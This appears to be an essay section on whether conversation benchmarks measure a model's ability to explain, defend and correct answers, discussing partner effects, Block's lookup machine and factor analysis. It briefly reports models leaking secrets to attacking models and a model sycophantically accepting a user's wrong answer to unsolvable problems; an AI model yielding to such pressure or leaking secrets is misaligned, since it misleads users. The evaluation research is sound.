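The physics benchmark would give each model a list of percentages. A sceptic could accept every percentage as accurate and still deny that they measure an ability to discuss a subject. The sceptic's argument has five premises: two speakers make a conversation together, no two conversations take the same path, tests designed for people may not suit models, behaviour can't reveal understanding, and scores on the different parts don't rise and fall together.

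These premises weaken some claims about the ability more than others. A modest claim is that a test can measure parts of the ability under stated conditions. For example, a tester might report that a model keeps 94% of its right answers after one unsound objection about introductory physics. A bolder claim is that a single total score is meaningful. The boldest is that such scores show that the model understands the subject. A headline such as "the best model at discussing physics" suggests all three.

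| If this premise is true | Can we measure the parts? | Does a total mean something? | Do the scores show understanding? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two speakers make a conversation | Yes, for a stated partner | Only for a stated mix of partners | Not affected |
| Every conversation takes its own path | Yes, from a fair sample | Yes, from a fair sample | Not affected |
| Models misunderstand in ways people don't | Yes, for similar questions | Yes, for similar questions | Doubtful |
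| Behaviour can't reveal understanding | Yes | Not affected | No |
| Scores on the parts don't move together | Yes | Only as a summary for a stated use | Not affected |

### Two speakers, one score

A patient user can rescue a poor explanation, and a confused one can spoil a good one. The voice-model experiments of Kim and colleagues measured how much the partner matters. In one task, a model held a secret, such as which cottage a guest was staying in, and another model tried to extract it. The defender leaked the secret in these percentages of conversations:

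| Defender | PersonaPlex attacking | MiniCPM-o attacking | Raon attacking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniCPM-o | 30 | 30 | 28 |
| PersonaPlex | 46 | 36 | 31 |
| Raon | 63 | 41 | 39 |

Raon leaked 39% to 63% of the time, depending on the attacker, so a test with one fixed partner would give an arbitrary rate in that range, as Kim and colleagues conclude. But a test with any one of these attackers would have ranked the three defenders in the same order.

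The researchers also split the variation in scores into shares due to the model, its partner, and the particular pairing of the two. The pairing's share matters most for comparing models. Suppose model A succeeds with 80% of patient users and 40% of curt ones, while model B succeeds with 60% and 20%. The type of user accounts for 80% of the variation and the model for the other 20%, but A is still 20 points better with both types because the pairing accounts for none.

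Now suppose A succeeds with 80% of patient users and 20% of curt ones, while B succeeds with 40% and 60%. Both models average 50%, and the pairing of model and user accounts for 80% of the variation in success rates. Which model is better therefore depends on the user.

In the experiments, how well a model kept to its assigned role depended mostly on the model itself, which accounted for 78% and 96% of the variation in two versions of the task. Whether it took its turn when its partner stopped speaking depended mostly on the partner (65%). Among the four measures of turn-taking, the pairing mattered most for short responses such as "mm-hm" (32%). These shares are rough because the study had only three models, and the results may differ for text conversations.

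Pairing effects occur in text. In the audit of SycEval, moving one instruction made one small model give in more often and another less often. If the order of two models keeps changing across scripts or simulated users, a tester should not rank them.

### No two conversations alike

Even with the same user, two models soon end up in different conversations. One explains the pebble clearly and the user moves on to salt water, while the other makes an odd remark about density and has to explain it. We can still compare the models as long as we use the same rule to produce their conversations, just as we can compare chess players' records against the same opponents even though their games differ.

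The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, gives a statistical argument for this. Imagine throwing darts at random at a black board with a red region of unknown size. If 75 of 100 darts land in the red, the region very probably covers more than half of the board, although you have tested only 100 points. Similarly, if a model can handle at most half of all conversations of some kind, the chance that it will handle more than three quarters of k randomly chosen ones is below

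e^(−k/16).

For 100 conversations, this is about 1 in 500. The formula doesn't include the number of possible conversations, so it doesn't matter that there are far too many to test.

To support a general claim, test items have to be drawn at random from a defined set, and benchmark writers seldom do this. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 17.1% of benchmarks drew any of their items this way, and 12.3% relied entirely on readily accessible datasets. A thousand physics questions that one team thought of support a claim about conversations of that kind, but they are a poor basis for a claim about discussion in general.

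### Tests built on human mistakes

As Mancoridis and colleagues argued, exams rely on people making a few predictable mistakes, which models may not share. They accept that a model scoring 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another sample of the same kind. But they reject inferring from that score that the model can do everything else a person with the same score could do.

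The remedy is to test those other things directly, as the physics benchmark does with its questions about salt water and anchors. Testers also have to look for mistakes that no student would make. Human exams hardly ever repeat a question in different words, but Bean and colleagues recommend doing so for models, because small changes in wording can change a model's answers. They also point out that AIME, the high-school competition, bars calculators, so its problems use convenient numbers. A good score on AIME doesn't predict how well a model will calculate with larger numbers.

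The unsound objections in the physics benchmark have a similar weakness, because they come from misconceptions that fool people. A model might reject all of them and still accept a claim that would fool hardly anyone, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when a user suggested 36 as the answer to problems that had no answer. The benchmark's writers should also include objections that have misled other models.

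### Block's machine

Turing expected follow-up questions to expose a candidate who had only memorised answers. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Ned Block, 1981) describes a machine that could answer an hour of follow-up questions from memory alone.

A team of programmers lists every conversation that people could type in an hour and keeps those in which one side's replies are all sensible. The list is enormous but finite. When the examiner types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types its second sentence. After the examiner's next message, the machine finds the conversations that match all three sentences so far and types the fourth sentence of one of them. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write down whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would have said.

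The machine replies sensibly to anything the examiner types, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". It only looks up its replies, and any wit in them comes from the programmers. So two systems could behave identically in every conversation even if only one was intelligent.

This argument is compatible with the claim that we can measure parts of the ability. Block accepts that the machine can reply sensibly, and denies only that this makes it intelligent, by which he means having thought or reason. If the machine took the physics test, it would explain, defend and correct its answers as well as Aunt Bertha could, and its scores would be accurate.

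Block's lookup-table argument is much stronger as an argument about understanding. One common reply is that the machine is impossibly large. Block estimates that if each of the 100 sentences in an hour's conversation is chosen from 10¹⁵ meaningful ones, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) makes the more general point that a lookup table works but needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation.

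Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long such a machine could keep going. He assumed that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries five bits of information, or about 16.7 bits a second. The number of possible conversations then doubles 16.7 times every second, so the longest conversation that a table can cover, in seconds, is

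log₂(storage capacity in bits) / 16.7.

Shieber imagined a machine with a radius of almost seven billion light years that stores one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres on a side. It would hold about 5 × 10¹⁸³ bits, or roughly 2⁶¹⁰, and would run out of storage after 37 seconds. Because signals also need time to cross the machine, the limit falls to about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic storage density would run out in less than six seconds.

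Block anticipated objections about the table's size. He is attacking a definition of intelligence, so the machine only has to be logically possible. If his opponents add that an intelligent system must not use an enormous table, they concede that its inner workings matter. Shieber agrees that the machine is conceivable and that passing a conversation test therefore doesn't logically prove intelligence. But a tester needs evidence rather than a definition, and anything that converses sensibly for several minutes can't be relying on a complete table.

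McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questions whether the machine, if it existed, would be unintelligent. If someone had written a program that worked like a human mind, another program could work out all its possible replies in advance and store them in a table, much as programmers sometimes speed up a calculation by storing its results. No person would have thought of those replies, so the programmers couldn't take credit for them. McDermott argues that if the original program was intelligent, we can't simply assume that the faster version isn't. This reply depends on such a program being possible, which a sceptic might also deny.

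Block's paper also describes a smaller machine that is harder to dismiss. It combines a small number of stored conversations with tricks like those of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords such as "father". It would only need to converse as well as an ordinary person, who also misreads questions and loses interest. Shieber's calculation doesn't rule this machine out. It is also closer to what sceptics suspect language models are, which is a great deal of memorised text with tricks to cover the gaps. Memorised text is less useful for answering reworded questions and new problems, so good results on them are evidence against this suspicion but don't rule it out.

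Another of Block's examples applies to tests of correction. A man plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. He plays brilliantly, but only by using their skill. A model that copies the right answer from a user's objection does much the same.

Shieber writes that some philosophers treat intelligence like a cold, whose symptoms a person can fake because the real illness is a hidden germ. Others treat it like fluency in Italian, which nobody could fake through an hour of perfect conversation. The ability to discuss a subject and correct mistakes is like fluency in Italian. Anyone who thinks that understanding is like a cold will not be convinced by any set of scores, and would need evidence about how the model produces its replies. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) proposes measuring models' behaviour in the meantime,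 without assuming or ruling out a mind behind it.

### Is there one ability behind the parts?

Model A in the last section kept 94% of its right answers but used only 55% of the sound objections. One task may be harder than the other, so this gap does not show that they are separate abilities. A better test is whether models that do well on one part also tend to do well on the others.

Psychologists have long faced this question with intelligence and personality, which they can't observe directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes how Wallach and colleagues, among others, want to evaluate models as social scientists would. In this approach, a score is evidence about a hidden ability, and testers have to show that the evidence is good. According to Bean and colleagues, scores should correlate with other tests of the same ability (*convergent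 validity*), not correlate with tests of different abilities (*discriminant validity*), and predict future performance (*predictive validity*). Only 53.4% of the benchmarks in their review came with any evidence of validity, and only 35.2% came with a comparison to similar benchmarks.

Factor analysis is a way to infer hidden abilities from the correlations between scores on different parts of a test. If a single ability affected every part, a model's score on each part would be its ability multiplied by a fixed number for that part, called a loading, plus some error. On a standard scale, the correlation between two parts is the product of their loadings, so parts with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 would have a correlation of 0.72.

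Suppose instead that using sound objections and solving new problems have a correlation of 0.8, as do explaining answers and defending them, but that each skill in one pair has a correlation of only 0.1 with each skill in the other. No set of four loadings on a single ability can produce this pattern, so the analysis needs at least two abilities.

Differences between models' scores on general benchmarks largely reflect one ability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten common benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) covered 134 models and eight safety benchmarks, and found that one factor explained only 47% of the variation and that the best solution had three factors.

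One of the three factors was how strictly a model refuses requests. Models that scored well on refusing tended to do badly on a benchmark that penalises needless refusals. This resembles the link between resisting bad objections and ignoring good ones.

The evidence for conversation is more limited. Ye and colleagues compared the rankings of 22 models on six kinds of long-conversation task. All the correlations between rankings were positive, but the ranking for keeping track of changing requirements correlated only moderately, at 0.47 to 0.64, with four of the other five. This suggests that the tasks depend partly on a shared ability and partly on separate ones.

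*UniDial-EvalKit* (2026) found correlations as low as −0.80 between scores for analysing errors in maths solutions and scores on some tasks from LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations. A total score would be meaningless if such correlations were typical, but chance usually exaggerates the most extreme values in a large table. None of these studies analysed the five skills that the physics benchmark is meant to cover.

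Scores for different parts of the ability can also correlate weakly even if the parts aren't separate abilities, for example because the scores are unreliable. The observed correlation is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities. A strong model makes few errors to object to, so its score for using sound objections might have a reliability of only 0.5. Even if this skill were perfectly correlated with another whose score had a reliability of 0.9, the observed correlation would be √(0.5 × 0.9), or about 0.67.

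A difference in readiness to change answers can have the same effect. An earlier example compared one model with a warranted revision rate of 60% and an unwarranted rate of 10% with another whose rates were 90% and 40%. The first is better at resisting bad objections and the second at using good ones, which looks like two abilities. Signal detection theory, which Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin recommend for testing models, separates how well someone tells two things apart from how readily they say yes. It measures the former as

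z(warranted rate) − z(unwarranted rate),

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For the first model this is 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53, and for the second it is 1.28 − (−0.25) = 1.53. On this measure, the two models are equally good at telling sound objections from unsound ones, and differ only in how easily they change their minds.

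### More than general ability?

The parts could also correlate simply because larger models do almost everything better. Kearns found that ordinary factor analysis of leaderboard results produced a dominant factor that seemed to be a proxy for model size. A statistical model in which size influences abilities, and abilities influence scores, fitted the results better. A study of conversation should likewise account for size before treating a common factor as conversational ability.

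A small comparison in *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) suggests that conversation tests measure something different from other benchmarks. It ranked five recent models by how well they played dialogue games and compared that ranking with four others. Of the ten possible pairs of models, the dialogue games put eight in the same order as LMArena's preference votes, seven in the same order as GPQA's science questions, six for Humanity's Last Exam, and five for BrowseComp, a web-research test. Much of the disagreement came from Nemotron-3-Ultra, which was third of the five at the games but 91st on LMArena. With so few models, this is only a hint, since two unrelated rankings would agree on at least eight of the ten pairs about 12% of the time.

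Of the measures discussed here, LMArena's votes also come closest to measuring an outcome in real use. Apparently nobody has tested whether scores for explaining, correcting and defending answers predict how much users learn or how many mistakes end up in their work. A study could give students different models as tutors and later examine the students without them. The conversation scores would need to predict the exam results better than the models' ordinary accuracy does.

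Suppose the conversation scores have a correlation of 0.6 with the students' results, accuracy has a correlation of 0.7 with them, and the two sets of model scores have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. The correlation that remains after allowing for accuracy is

(0.6 − 0.7 × 0.8) / √((1 − 0.7²) × (1 − 0.8²)) = 0.09.

The conversation test would have added almost nothing. If its scores correlated at only 0.5 with accuracy, the remaining correlation would be 0.40, and the test would be well worth running. A developer might advertise the same 0.6 in both cases.

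### What a total could still mean

A total may still be useful if the parts turn out to be separate abilities. Someone can rate flats by rent, size and travel time without supposing that one hidden quality causes all three, and the homework total in the last section works the same way. Separate abilities would only mean that the total can't be presented as a measure of a single ability.

Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin prefer a profile to a ranking because one model can be more accurate than another and also easier to sway. They would limit each profile to one version of a model and one domain, so a model that did well in introductory physics would have to be tested again in law, and again after its next update.
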